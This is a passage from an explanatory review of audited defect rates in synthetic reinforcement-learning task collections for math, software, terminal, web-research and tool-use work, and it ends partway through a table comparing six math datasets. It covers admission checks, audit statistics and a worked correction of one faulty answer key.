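# Measured defect rates in released synthetic reinforcement learning task datasets

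## What these task collections contain and what counts as a defect

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with a known answer or software bugs that a test suite can detect. It needs thousands of tasks, and people produce them slowly. New software tasks appear only as fast as developers report and fix real bugs, and *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) gives this as the reason for having models produce the bugs instead. Universities and companies have published large collections in which language models wrote some or all of the questions, stored answers, tests, and computing environments. Auditors of released collections found incorrect answers, impossible tasks, and tests that reject good work or accept bad work, at rates from a few percent to more than half. The rates vary partly because the collections differ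 and partly because the auditors counted different things.

A *task* here means one training item. It consists of an instruction or question, any environment it runs in, and a *verifier*, which is the answer key, test suite or program that determines whether an attempt earns reward.

### From attempt to reward

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on building reasoning tasks automatically, describes the basic procedure. The training program draws a question, and the model produces a batch of solutions. The verifier returns 1 for each solution it judges correct and 0 for the others. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions that scored 1 more likely and solutions that scored 0 less likely. Some systems also use intermediate scores. In *SynCo* (2026), where one model writes tasks for another to solve, a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0.9.

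In this basic form, the program has no other information about what is correct. If a verifier returns 1 for a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a right one. Experiments are needed to determine how much harm this does.

### Three tasks, part by part

The math example comes from NuminaMath, a public collection of about 860,000 problems with solutions. A model produced 62,108 of them from seed problems at the level of the AMC and AIME, two American school competitions. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) reproduces one of these. A rabbit starts at the point (2,3) on a board that runs from (0,0) to (6,5) and hops one unit at a time in a random direction until it reaches an edge. The task is to choose, from five options, the probability that it ends on the top or bottom edge. The model wrote the question, the options and the worked solution, whose last line, 17/24,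 serves as the *answer key*. The task has no environment, and its verifier consists of the answer key and a short comparison program. The program in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extracts the final boxed expression from the response and compares it with the stored answer, numerically or symbolically.

The stored answer, 17/24, is wrong. The probability at each interior point is the average of the probabilities at its four neighbours, with the top and bottom edges counting as 1 and the sides as 0. Symmetry reduces the twenty interior points to six unknowns, and the six equations give 4/7 for the rabbit's starting point. None of the options is 4/7, so a model scores 0 for solving the problem correctly and 1 for guessing 17/24. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses NuminaMath without its synthetic subsets because their answers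 may be incorrect.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,135 software tasks built from commits, the recorded changes in a project's history. One task concerns thumbnails in PIL, a Python library for images. Its environment is a container, a sealed copy of a working computer, that holds the library's code as it stood before the commit. Human developers wrote both that code and the *reference solution*, the solution that ships with a task and is assumed to be correct (for software, the reference patch). The instruction is a bug report that a model wrote after seeing the commit message, the code change and the test output from before and after the change. The reported bug is that the thumbnail function loads the image too early, so a later step meant to save work does nothing.

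The verifier is a set of fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the new. Jain and colleagues used the commit's own fail-to-pass tests if it had them. Otherwise, a model that could see the reference patch wrote them.

In a terminal task, a model operates a computer by typing commands. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, generated 6,078 of these tasks from public "skills", which are packages of procedural instructions for software agents. In an invented example of the process, a model builds a container with a folder of invoices and a table of exchange rates. It then inspects the container and writes an instruction asking for a file of totals per customer, followed by a script that produces the file. After the system runs the script, a model uses the starting and final states to write the verifier, a series of tests that open the file and compare the totals. The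 environment may include material downloaded from the web, but no person wrote any part of the task itself.

### How much of a task a model wrote

The rabbit and invoice tasks are fully generated, but a model generated much less of *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). *SWE-smith* introduced bugs into 128 Python projects whose tests mostly passed, and kept each bug that made at least one passing test fail. A model produced 22,060 of the 50,137 resulting bugs, either by inserting a fault on request or by rewriting a function from its header and documentation. Mechanical rules, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, produced another 15,641. The rest combine several bugs or undo a real past change. The original code is the reference solution and the project's own tests are the verifier, so both are about as sound as the project was. The weak part is the bug report, which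 a model wrote. Yang and colleagues state that they did not check these reports for missing requirements or leaked solutions. The failing tests stay in the repository, where the agent can read them, which partly makes up for this.

R2E-Gym pairs a real fix with a report written by a model. The Scale-SWE collection, described in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses models for more of each task. It starts from 6 million pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge) and ends with 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. One agent set up the environment, another wrote tests, and a third wrote the problem statement, so people wrote only the code and the patch. The third agent sees the tests because they may call a function that does not exist yet, and an agent attempting the task cannot know that function's name unless the problem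 statement gives it.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, released two collections that differ in who wrote the problem statements. In 32,079 tasks the statement is a developer's issue text, and in more than 120,000 others a model wrote it from the pull request. SWE-Gym also uses human-written problem statements. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, mined its tasks from eleven Python projects and spent about 200 hours configuring the environments by hand.

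| Collection | Tasks | Instruction | Starting code or files | Verifier | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, synthetic contest part | 62,108 | model | none | answer key from a model | model |
| FACET | 6,078 | model | model | model | model |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | model | human code plus an inserted bug | the project's tests | the original human code |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | model | human code | tests from a model | human patch |
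| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | model | human code | human tests, or a model's where none existed | human patch |
| SWE-rebench V2, pull-request part | over 120,000 | model | human code | human tests | human patch |
| SWE-rebench V2, issue part | 32,079 | human | human code | human tests | human patch |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | human | human code | human tests | human patch |

In their experiments, SWE-smith, R2E-Gym, Scale-SWE and SWE-Gym mostly trained a model to imitate attempts that passed the tests, rather than using reinforcement learning. With either method, the verifier's result determines what the model learns from. The same task formats are also used for reinforcement learning. The software environments in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a released model, accept tasks in both R2E-Gym and SWE-smith form.

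### Five kinds of defect

| Defect | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The stored answer is not the correct one. | "How many primes are smaller than 30?" The key holds 9; there are 10. |
| Unsolvable task | No attempt can complete the task as stated, because of a contradiction, missing material or a broken environment. | The instruction asks for the contents of an encrypted archive. The password is nowhere in the container. |
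| Underspecified task | The verifier demands something that neither the instruction nor the environment reveals. | The instruction asks for a summary in JSON, a common data format. The tests look for a field named "total_eur". |
| False negative | The verifier rejects a correct attempt. | The instruction asks for the customers who owe money, in any order. The test accepts only alphabetical order. |
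| False positive | The verifier accepts a wrong attempt. | The instruction asks for a sorting function. The only test sorts the list 3, 1, 2, so a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes. |

These categories overlap. The wrong answer key in the primes example produces a false negative for anyone who answers 10 and a false positive for anyone who answers 9. The missing field name produces a false negative for nearly every competent attempt. An auditor who reads tasks tends to record the cause, while one who runs attempts records the symptom, so two honest audits of the same collection can produce different numbers under different headings.

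Underspecification is the hardest defect to judge. If every other file in the container uses "total_eur", a careful agent could infer the name, so people could disagree about whether the environment "reveals" it. The visible tests in SWE-smith raise the same difficulty, because a vague bug report is less of a defect when the agent can open the test that the report left out.

### The admission check

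Most collections of executable tasks apply an automatic test before release. This *admission check* requires the verifier to fail the starting state and to pass the reference solution. Shi and colleagues write the FACET version as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a task T with environment E, reference solution S and verifier V gains admission when the following expression is true:

A(T) = B(E) ∧ ¬V(e₀) ∧ (e₁ ≠ ⊥) ∧ V(e₁)

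Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". B(E) is true if the environment builds. The container starts in state e₀, and e₁ is its state after S has run, or ⊥ if the run fails. V(e) is true if the verifier accepts state e.

The software collections use similar rules. Zhao and colleagues require every fail-to-pass test to fail on the old code and every test to pass once the reference patch is applied. Badertdinov and colleagues require at least one fail-to-pass test and run each task three times, dropping any whose results change between runs. SWE-Gym requires only that the human patch pass more tests than the original code did. SWE-smith instead starts from working code, adds a bug, and requires the bug to make at least one test fail.

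The check removes environments that will not build, tasks that are already complete at the start, and verifiers that reject their own reference solution. But the formula does not include the instruction, so A(T) would be the same if the instruction were blank or belonged to another task. The check therefore cannot detect instructions that are underspecified or contradict themselves. The encrypted archive task also passes if the reference script contains the password, because the check runs that script without testing whether anyone else could obtain the password.

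The formula also applies V to only two states, e₀ and e₁. A model in training will produce thousands of attempts, nearly all of which end in some other state. A false negative is a correct end state, different from e₁, that V rejects. A false positive is a wrong end state, different from e₀, that V accepts. The sorting task satisfies the formula because an empty function fails its one test and a real sorting function passes, but this does not establish that V judges other functions correctly.

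The reference solution and the verifier can also share a mistake. If the script in the invoice task converts currencies in the wrong direction and the tests expect the resulting totals, V(e₁) is true and the task enters the dataset with a wrong answer key. This is probably more common when a single model writes both the script and the tests, and more common still when it writes the tests after seeing the script's output.

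Shi and colleagues generated tasks from the same 100 source scenarios, varying the order in which they wrote the solution and the verifier. When they wrote the solution first, 46 of 99 candidates passed the check on the first try, compared with 22 of 91 when they wrote the verifier first. They attribute the difference to better alignment between solution and verifier, and they may well be right. But a verifier that copied the solution's quirks would also raise the pass rate, and the acceptance criterion cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Shi and colleagues do try to guard against over-fitted tests by favouring checks on the final state over checks on the exact commands.

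In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) point out that, in software tasks, a reference patch that makes failing tests pass and breaks nothing else does not show that the tests judge other people's patches reliably. Some groups add a second filter based on the instruction. For their issue-based tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues use three *model judges* (language models that rate a task or an attempt) to assess whether the issue text is adequate for implementation, and keep a task only if all three judge it adequate.

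Math problems have no starting state that could fail, so math datasets rely on other checks. *SynCo* screens each generated problem for completeness, well-posedness, and consistency between solution and final answer, then drops problems when too few independent solutions support the answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls such agreement "indirect evidence of validity" when the problem itself is generated. Models with similar training can misread an ambiguous question in the same way, and they can all give an answer to a question that has none.

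### From flagged tasks to a defect rate

A defect rate is the share of audited items with a given defect, so it means little unless readers know what was counted, such as whole tasks or individual tests. FACET tasks have 22.77 tests on average, while tasks in Tmax, another terminal collection, have 3.29. If 1% of the tests in each collection were wrong, independently of one another, about 20% of tasks with FACET's average number of tests would contain at least one bad test, compared with 3% of tasks with Tmax's average.

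Rates per rewarded attempt depend on which model made the attempts. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect attempts and never rejects a correct one. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, the verifier also accepts one of its 20 failures, so about 1% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If a weaker model solves 10 of the 100, the verifier accepts four or five of its 90 failures, so about 31% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

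Auditors rarely inspect a whole collection, so a defect rate from a random sample comes with a confidence interval. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen tasks are defective, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, puts the true rate between 22% and 40% at 95% confidence. If 300 of 1,000 are defective, the range narrows to 27–33%. Finding no defects in a sample of ten tasks is still compatible with a defect rate of 28%. These intervals assume random sampling. An auditor who looks only at tasks that strong models failed will find more defects, and the resulting rate does not describe the whole collection.

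The auditor also makes mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of defective tasks that the auditor flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound tasks that the auditor leaves alone. If the true defect rate is p, the flagged share consists of the defective tasks caught plus the sound tasks wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

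true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an auditor with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 each flags 30% of tasks. The true defect rate is then (0.3 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. In a set of 1,000 tasks, 250 would be defective, and the auditor would flag 225 of those plus 75 of the 750 sound tasks, for a total of 300. The correction also widens the interval. If the 30% came from a sample of 100 tasks, the range of 22–40% becomes 15–37%, and any uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity would widen it further.

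The correction matters most for collections with few defects. If the same auditor checks 1,000 tasks of which 20 are defective, it will flag 116, of which 98 are sound. Raw flag counts from a fallible auditor therefore greatly overstate low defect rates, though they can understate high ones because missed defects can outnumber false alarms.

Few audits report sensitivity and specificity measured on the collection they examine, and figures from elsewhere may not carry over. Shi and Jin trained a model to judge math solutions and tested it on real competition problems. With repeated votes, it reached about 97.5% accuracy on the 2024 AIME and 96.0% on the 2025 AIME, while OpenAI's o1-mini, tested for comparison, dropped from 80.9% to 75.3%. Those problems are well posed, whereas some generated problems have no right answer. A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty argument. Their model was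 right to reject the solution to the rabbit problem, but part of its stated reason was that the bottom edge counts as a failure, which contradicts the question.

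## People inspecting random samples of generated tasks

The admission check does not examine the instruction, so a task that makes no sense can still pass. The most direct way to find such tasks is to have people read a random sample. Auditors read each sampled task alongside its reference solution and verifier, and mark each part as sound or faulty.

### Competitive programming

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on contest-style programming tasks whose questions, solutions and tests all came from other models. For each task, models wrote a set of test inputs and several candidate programs. The pipeline ran every candidate on every input and recorded the most common output for each input as the expected one. It then chose the candidate that scored best on half of the tests as the reference solution, provided that candidate also did well on the other half. Finally,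 GPT-5 attempted the tasks, and Wu and colleagues discarded the roughly 36.9% on which it passed no tests.

They also read 150 tasks drawn at random from the data for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate stored solutions). They judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined and the other 15 badly defined. The reference solution was wrong in 19 tasks (12.7%), and the expected test outputs were also wrong in 12.7%. The Wilson interval is 8% to 19% for each of these error rates and 6% to 16% for the share of badly defined tasks.

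The same problem caused 94% of the wrong outputs. Some of the tasks ask for a function with a given name and arguments but do not specify how a program should read its input or print its result. For these tasks, the expected output in the tests was empty, probably because a candidate that only defines the function prints nothing when it runs. If most candidates do this, the vote records empty output as the right answer to every input. The tests then reject a program that prints the correct result and accept one that does nothing.

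Voting cannot catch this fault, because the candidates do agree. Holding back half of the tests does not help either, because the held-back tests also have empty expected outputs, and GPT-5 would pass them if it also wrote a bare function. A person who opens the test file sees the problem immediately. A one-line rule can then remove it, and Wu and colleagues added such a filter before building the final training set.

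The 12.7% therefore describes the data before the fix. If the 94% holds for tasks as well as for individual outputs, the filter would remove about 18 of the 19 tasks with wrong outputs. That would leave one such task in 132, or under 1%, with an interval reaching about 4%. This projection from the first sample covers only the test outputs. It is unclear how many of the wrong reference solutions and badly defined tasks the filter would remove.

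Wu and colleagues also estimated errors on 500 problems from TACO, a collection of programming competition problems, where they could compare the votes with known outputs. With eight candidates per problem, the vote got 94.7% of the test outputs right. The chosen reference solutions passed 92.15% of the true tests on average, which Wu and colleagues report as an error rate of 7.85%. But only 85% of those solutions passed all of their tests, so 15% of the problems had a wrong reference solution. The 12.7% from the human audit is best compared with this 15%, because both are shares of tasks. The TACO experiment probably could not have revealed the empty outputs, since competition problems normally specify what to print.

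Other collections also rely on agreement between models. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built AceCode-87K by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing coding questions and "imagine" about 20 tests for each. A second model then wrote one program per question. Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that this program failed, and then every question with fewer than five tests left. This removed about 39% of the tests and left 87,149 of the 124,006 questions. The procedure keeps a wrong test whenever the second model makes the same mistake, and deletes a correct test whenever the second model's program gets it wrong. The survival counts don't measure how often either happens.

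### Web research

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) built about 8,000 tasks for agents that search the web and write up their findings. The *objective* tasks have answers that can be checked against outside evidence. Their verifier is a Python script written by GPT-5 that checks the answer against a tree of requirements called a rubric. In the *open-ended* tasks, the agent writes a report, and a model judge scores it against a rubric and a reference report.

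Xie and colleagues commissioned two rounds of manual review. In the first, four graduate students examined the scripts for 50 objective tasks. Two scripts would not run, and six (12%, with an interval of 6–24%) contained errors. Some required things that the task never mentioned. Others checked an answer's wording but not whether it was true, or had no rule for rejecting an answer that cited no sources.

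The second round covered the final data for supervised fine-tuning. Ten people read 100 objective tasks, and five people read 100 open-ended tasks. An objective task could take more than an hour to read, because it can have over 100 rubric items and 2,000 lines of code. The readers first practised on shared examples, and their agreement exceeded 95% on every criterion.

| Part | Passed, of 100 | Faults |
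|---|---|---|
| Objective: rubric | 99 | one item with a hard-coded answer |
| Objective: question | 99 | one question omits a constraint that its rubric contains |
| Objective: script | 97 | the same hard-coded answer; two scripts that add constraints |
| Objective: stored final answer | 100 | none |
| Open-ended: task | 98 | two underspecified tasks |
| Open-ended: rubric | 96 | one missing aspect, two partly redundant criteria, one unnecessary requirement |
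| Open-ended: stored report | 98 | one report omits key points, one repeats paragraphs |

The hard-coded answer appears twice in the table, so at most four of the 100 objective tasks had any fault, with an interval of 2–10%. Three of the four are probably underspecified, meaning the script enforces a requirement that is not in the question.

These low rates are due in large part to how tasks were selected. A teacher model attempted each task five times, with more tries and hints after a failure. An objective task joined the fine-tuning data only if its script gave one of those attempts full marks, so impossible tasks and scripts that reject everything were unlikely to get in. Xie and colleagues credit this step for the improvement between the two rounds. The 864 objective tasks that the teacher never solved became the reinforcement learning set, which the second round did not sample. Some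 of those tasks are presumably just hard, but others may have gone unsolved because they are broken.

A rough calculation suggests how large the difference could be. The automatic filters left 5,934 objective tasks, of which the teacher solved about 5,070. If 12% of all the scripts contain errors, as in the first round, there are about 710 faulty scripts. If 3% of the solved tasks have a faulty script, as in the second round, they account for about 150 of these. The other 560 would belong to the 864 reinforcement learning tasks, so nearly two-thirds of those tasks would have faulty scripts. Replacing the 12% with 6%, the bottom of the first interval, lowers that share to about a quarter. Both estimates are weak, because the first round covered only 50 scripts, possibly from an earlier stage of filtering, and the two groups of readers may have had different standards. Still, the audited rate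 of a few percent is a poor guide to the defect rate among the tasks that supply rewards.

Xie and colleagues also compared 110 of the scripts' verdicts with human judgments, and 108 matched. The other two were false positives, in which a script accepted a wrong answer. The scripts' overall error rate was therefore 1.8%, but their false-positive rate depends on how many of the 110 answers were wrong. The rate would be 10% if 20 were wrong and 2.5% if 80 were.

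### Terminal, office and desktop work

In *NexForge*, Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026) generated 3,600 terminal tasks and 2,000 office tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or reviewing a document. They inspected 100 task packages, drawn from both collections and from variants built for comparison. They scored each package from 1 to 5 on clarity of the instruction, completeness of the materials, whether the workspace runs, difficulty, and absence of leaked solutions. Most packages scored at least 4 on every criterion, and none scored below 3 on any. The most common complaint was that a task involved more work than its stated time allowed.

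These scores do not convert into a defect rate, since a 3 for clarity could mean anything from clumsy wording to a missing requirement. The tasks also have no verifiers. Zhao, Lei and colleagues made them to collect attempts for imitation, and acknowledge that the tasks cannot serve as reinforcement learning environments in this form. Their rollout counts are more informative about broken environments. Of the 3,600 terminal packages, 99 (2.8%) never produced a usable attempt, and some of these failed to build or would not run in the sandbox. All 2,000 office packages produced at least one usable attempt.

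In *AgentSynth* (2025), readers judged 91 of 100 generated desktop computer tasks feasible and realistic, and found the steps coherent in 90. They asked whether a real user could plausibly complete the task with standard software, so the nine failures may include tasks that are strange but possible. The sample took about 16 tasks from each difficulty level, so the 9% failure rate applies to the whole collection only if the levels are about equally common.

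*TerminalWorld* (2026) is a benchmark for testing models, but its audit gives a useful measure of how much readers differ. Its tasks come from recordings of real terminal sessions. Three of its authors each read the same 150 of 1,530 generated tasks. To avoid being influenced by the generated text, each reader wrote down the user's aim from the recording's transcript before looking at the task. They found 11, 15 and 17 tasks that had strayed from that aim, so the rate ranged from 7.3% to 11.3% depending on the reader. A task that has strayed from its recording may still be good training material.

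### Tool use, checked by makers and outsiders

In a tool-use task, a model receives a request and a list of functions, and must call the right functions with the right arguments. The stored sequence of calls serves as the answer key. Many tool-use datasets were built for imitation learning, but the same defects would corrupt the reward in reinforcement learning.

*APIGen* (2024) reports that three people inspected 600 examples from its released dataset and found "minor issues" in 28 of them (4.7%), such as an inaccurate argument or an unnecessary call. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) later got a less favourable result in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*. They labelled 100 examples each from APIGen, ToolACE (another released dataset) and their own dataset, with the dataset names removed. The average pass rate over four criteria was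 79.7% for APIGen and 90.2% for ToolACE.

The average failure rate across the four criteria only gives a range for the share of faulty examples. The share equals the average if the same examples failed all four criteria, and is four times the average if no example failed more than one. The range is 20.3% to 81% for APIGen and 9.8% to 39% for ToolACE. Even the lower limit for APIGen is more than four times the makers' own figure.

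However, the two audits used different criteria. The *APIGen* readers checked factors such as argument values and the number of calls, while Greenstein and colleagues followed a broader method from an earlier audit. Greenstein and colleagues were also presenting a rival dataset, which is a reason for caution even with the names hidden. They describe the correctness of the three datasets as comparable.

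That earlier audit, *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), shares an author with theirs, Zohar Karnin. It examined ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two collections written with ChatGPT's help. Five people read 674 of the 1,100 instructions in ToolBench's test set. They found that 32.7% could not be solved with the functions supplied, for example because a request asked for a new email address but the functions could only list domains and fetch messages. They also found that 27.6% were missing details and 21.5% combined unrelated requests. The readers rewrote what they could and discarded 37.7% of the instructions.

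Iskander and colleagues labelled 50 training examples each from ToolBench and ToolAlpaca by hand and used the labels to test a ChatGPT-based judge. The judge's published accuracy, precision (the share of flagged examples that people also faulted) and recall (the share of faulted examples that it flagged) fit only a few combinations of whole numbers, so people must have faulted between 41 and 44 of the 50 ToolBench examples and 29 of the 50 from ToolAlpaca. The judge then flagged 84.0% of ToolBench's 125,000 training examples and 44.8% of ToolAlpaca's 4,200.

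The rates of 82–88% and 58% are very high, but Iskander and colleagues counted an example as faulty if it failed any of six criteria. Two of the criteria were coherence and using the fewest possible calls, and an example can fail either and still have a workable request and a correct answer. The readers also had trouble agreeing. On 20 shared ToolBench examples, their kappa score (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.67 for missing details and only 0.41 for solvability.

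*When2Call* (2025) is about deciding whether to call a tool at all. Its makers read about a tenth of the generated data after each revision of their prompts. In the final version, 82% of 100 questions and 94% of 150 answers were good. Occasionally, the supplied tool could be used to answer a question that was meant to be unanswerable with it.

### Who does the reading, and at what stage

| Data | Readers | Sample | Faulty share (95% interval) | Stage |
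|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Coder, test outputs | makers, Wu and colleagues | 150 tasks | 12.7% (8–19%) | before the empty-output filter |
| QUEST, scripts with rubric errors | makers' annotators, Xie and colleagues | 50 scripts | 12% (6–24%) | before the final selection |
| QUEST, objective tasks, any fault | makers' annotators, Xie and colleagues | 100 tasks | at most 4% (2–10%) | final fine-tuning data |
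| AgentSynth, infeasible or unrealistic | makers' annotators, *AgentSynth* | 100 tasks | 9% (5–16%) | generated dataset |
| When2Call, questions | makers, *When2Call* | 100 questions | 18% (12–27%) | final version |
| APIGen | makers' annotators, *APIGen* | 600 examples | 4.7% (3–7%) | released data |
| APIGen | outsiders, Greenstein and colleagues | 100 examples | at least 20% | released data |
| ToolACE | outsiders, Greenstein and colleagues | 100 examples | at least 10% | released data |
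| ToolBench, unsolvable test instructions | outsiders, Iskander and colleagues | 674 instructions | 32.7% (29–36%) | released data |
| ToolAlpaca, any of six faults | outsiders, Iskander and colleagues | 50 examples | 58% (44–71%) | released data |

Outsiders report higher defect rates than makers do. Some makers probably judge their own work leniently, but the outsiders also used broader criteria, and their highest rates come from the oldest collections. APIGen is the only dataset here that both groups examined. Outsiders can have a stake in the results too. Iskander and colleagues, for example, were proposing a method for filtering bad data, which looks more useful when there is a lot of it.

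The measured defect rate depends at least as much on the stage at which tasks are sampled as on who reads them. QUEST's automatic filters cut 17,000 objective tasks to 5,934 before the final audit. Greenstein and colleagues report that, while they were developing their own pipeline, 20–50% of the items at some intermediate stages failed automatic checks or informal review. The defect rates found in raw output and in the finished dataset could differ by a factor of ten even if the readers judged tasks the same way.

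Sample size limits all of these audits. A fault that affects 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100, and an auditor would need to read 299 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In X-Coder's fine-tuning data, which contains about 200,000 tasks, such a fault would affect about 2,000. At QUEST's pace of an hour or more per objective task, reading 299 tasks would take one person about two months of full-time work.

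People reading a task notice contradictions, missing details and absurd expected outputs much more easily than they can work out which wrong programs its test suite would accept. Wu and colleagues checked whether the expected outputs were correct, but a suite can have correct outputs and still test too little, as in the sorting task with a single test, which would have passed their audit.

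## Re-solving generated math problems to test their answer keys

Auditing a competition problem by hand means solving it. For *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) spent two months and about $50,000 having graduate students and reviewers label 6,000 math questions and answers, about $8 per item. At that price, checking the 62,108 contest problems that a model wrote for NuminaMath would cost about half a million dollars. Auditors of math data therefore leave most of the checking to models and inspect a few of the results themselves.

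### Solving afresh or examining the solution

A model re-solves a problem from the question alone, and a program compares its final answer with the answer key. In verification, a model reads the question and the stored solution together and judges whether the solution is correct. A fluent but wrong solution cannot mislead a model that is re-solving the problem, because the model never sees it. Re-solving fails when the model cannot solve the problem, but verification can still work because finding a mistake is often easier than finding a solution.

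Both methods produce suspicions. When a fresh answer differs from the key, there are at least five possible causes.

| Cause | Invented example | What repeated attempts tend to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | A 30-day month starts on a Monday. The key says it has four Mondays; it has five. | Agreement on a different answer |
| Ill-posed question | "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" | Scattered answers, or agreement on an unstated assumption, such as a square |
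| Several valid answers | "Name a prime between 20 and 30." The key holds 23. | A split between 23 and 29 |
| Formatting mismatch | The key holds "1/2" and the attempt ends in "50%". | The right value every time, and a mismatch every time |
| Problem too hard for the checker | A sound olympiad problem with a correct key | Scattered answers, with an occasional match |

A hard problem is not a defect, and a formatting mismatch is a fault in the program that compares answers. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models for math and code, specifies exact versions of the software libraries that compare symbolic answers and calls this configuration crucial. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Indian university entrance exams that was trained with a looser rule, which accepts any number within 1% of the key. This allows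 for rounding, but it also accepts 201 when the correct count is 200.

### The Heimdall audit of NuminaMath

Shi and Jin used verification to audit NuminaMath's synthetic contest problems. They had trained their verifier, Heimdall, with reinforcement learning on real competition problems with known answers. Another model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Heimdall received a reward of +1 for correctly judging a solution's final answer and −1 for misjudging it. Shi and Jin excluded problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, since these could teach the verifier to judge a problem's difficulty instead of looking for mistakes. This matters for an audit because a verifier that treated difficulty as a sign of error would reject many sound contest problems.

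Shi and Jin drew 8,192 of the 62,108 problems at random and ran Heimdall eight times on each problem and its stored solution. Each run returned 1 if it judged the final answer correct and 0 if not, for a total score of 0 to 8 per item. Heimdall rejected nearly half of the items with high confidence. Shi and Jin then checked ten of the items that scored 0 by hand and agreed with the verifier on all ten.

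With a sample of 8,192, sampling error moves the rate by only about one percentage point either way. The verifier's own mistakes matter far more, and ten checks are too few to measure them well. If Heimdall were wrong about a share q of the items it scored 0, the chance of ten correct verdicts in a row would be (1 − q)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches 26%. About a quarter of the rejections could therefore still be mistaken. If "nearly half" means 48%, removing that many mistakes would lower the rate to about 36%. Heimdall may also have accepted bad items, but Shi and Jin describe no hand checks of accepted items, so the number of these errors is unknown.

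Eight runs of the same model are not independent checks. In Shi and Jin's tests on the AIME, accuracy levelled off as they added votes, and they attributed the remaining failures to biases that more votes cannot remove. Verification may be less reliable for geometry. On three AIME problems that need spatial reasoning, Heimdall failed to pick out the single correct solution among 256. A correct geometry solution in NuminaMath could therefore score 0 in all eight runs for the same reason.

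Shi and Jin's published example of a bad item is the rabbit problem, a random walk from (2,3) on a 6-by-5 board whose answer, 4/7, is not among the options. The equations behind that answer show where the stored solution went wrong. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of ending on the top or bottom edge from (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), and d, e and f the probabilities from (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2). Every other interior point mirrors one of these, and the starting point mirrors (2,2), so the answer is e. Averaging over the four neighbours of each point gives:

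4a = 1 + b + d
4b = 1 + a + c + e
4c = 1 + 2b + f
3d = a + e
3e = b + d + f
3f = c + 2e

The last three equations have a 3 on the left because each point's mirror image is also one of its neighbours. The solution is a = 40/77, b = 5/7, c = 59/77, d = 4/11, e = 4/7 and f = 7/11.

The stored solution uses a single equation for the starting point and gives the neighbour (2,4) probability 1, as if it were on the top edge. The top edge is at height 5, and the correct probability for (2,4) is b, or 5/7. The mistake may come from the seed problem. The item closely resembles a 2020 AMC question about a frog that starts at (1,2) inside a 4-by-4 square and must end on a vertical side. One neighbour of the frog's starting point is on a vertical side, and the other three lie on the square's diagonals, where symmetry makes the probability 1/2, so the single equation (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 5/8 gives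 the answer. A 6-by-5 board has no such diagonals, so the short method doesn't work there. Shi and Jin suggest that the task was too hard for the model that generated it, and that the model then produced a solution that only looked consistent.

Shi and Jin report that, according to the page for version 1.5 of NuminaMath, its makers compared training runs and found that this data slightly hurt performance. The makers planned to remove all synthetic data until they could reliably generate good problems. The drop in performance is consistent with a high error rate but doesn't confirm it, since problems that are too easy or too repetitive can also make a training set worse.

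### Faulty problems and faulty solutions in six datasets

Heimdall's score does not distinguish faulty problems from sound problems with faulty solutions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to count the two separately in *RV-Syn*. They drew 1,000 items from each of six datasets and had GPT-4o classify each item as correct, a faulty problem (inconsistent, contradictory or without a solution), or a sound problem with a faulty solution.

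Wang and colleagues built one of the six datasets themselves. They had a model write a program that computes an answer and then describe a problem that the program solves. About 16% of the programs failed to run. The team then discarded 37% of the remaining problems because no newly written solution matched the program's output.

They also measured how often a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, reached the reference answer. Where a dataset had no trusted answers, they used the most common of eight answers from a larger model in the same family as the reference. The last column of the table gives the share of problems on which the small model did not reach the reference answer.

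| Dataset | Origin of the problems | Faulty problem | Faulty solution | Small model misses the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth2 | extracted from web pages | 0.9% | 10.6% | 29.4% |
| NuminaMath | human and model-written | 0.6% | 5.5% | 27.1% |
| MathScale | a model given topics and concepts | 1.6% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Jiuzhang3.0 | a model given math texts | 2.4% | 6.5% | not reported |
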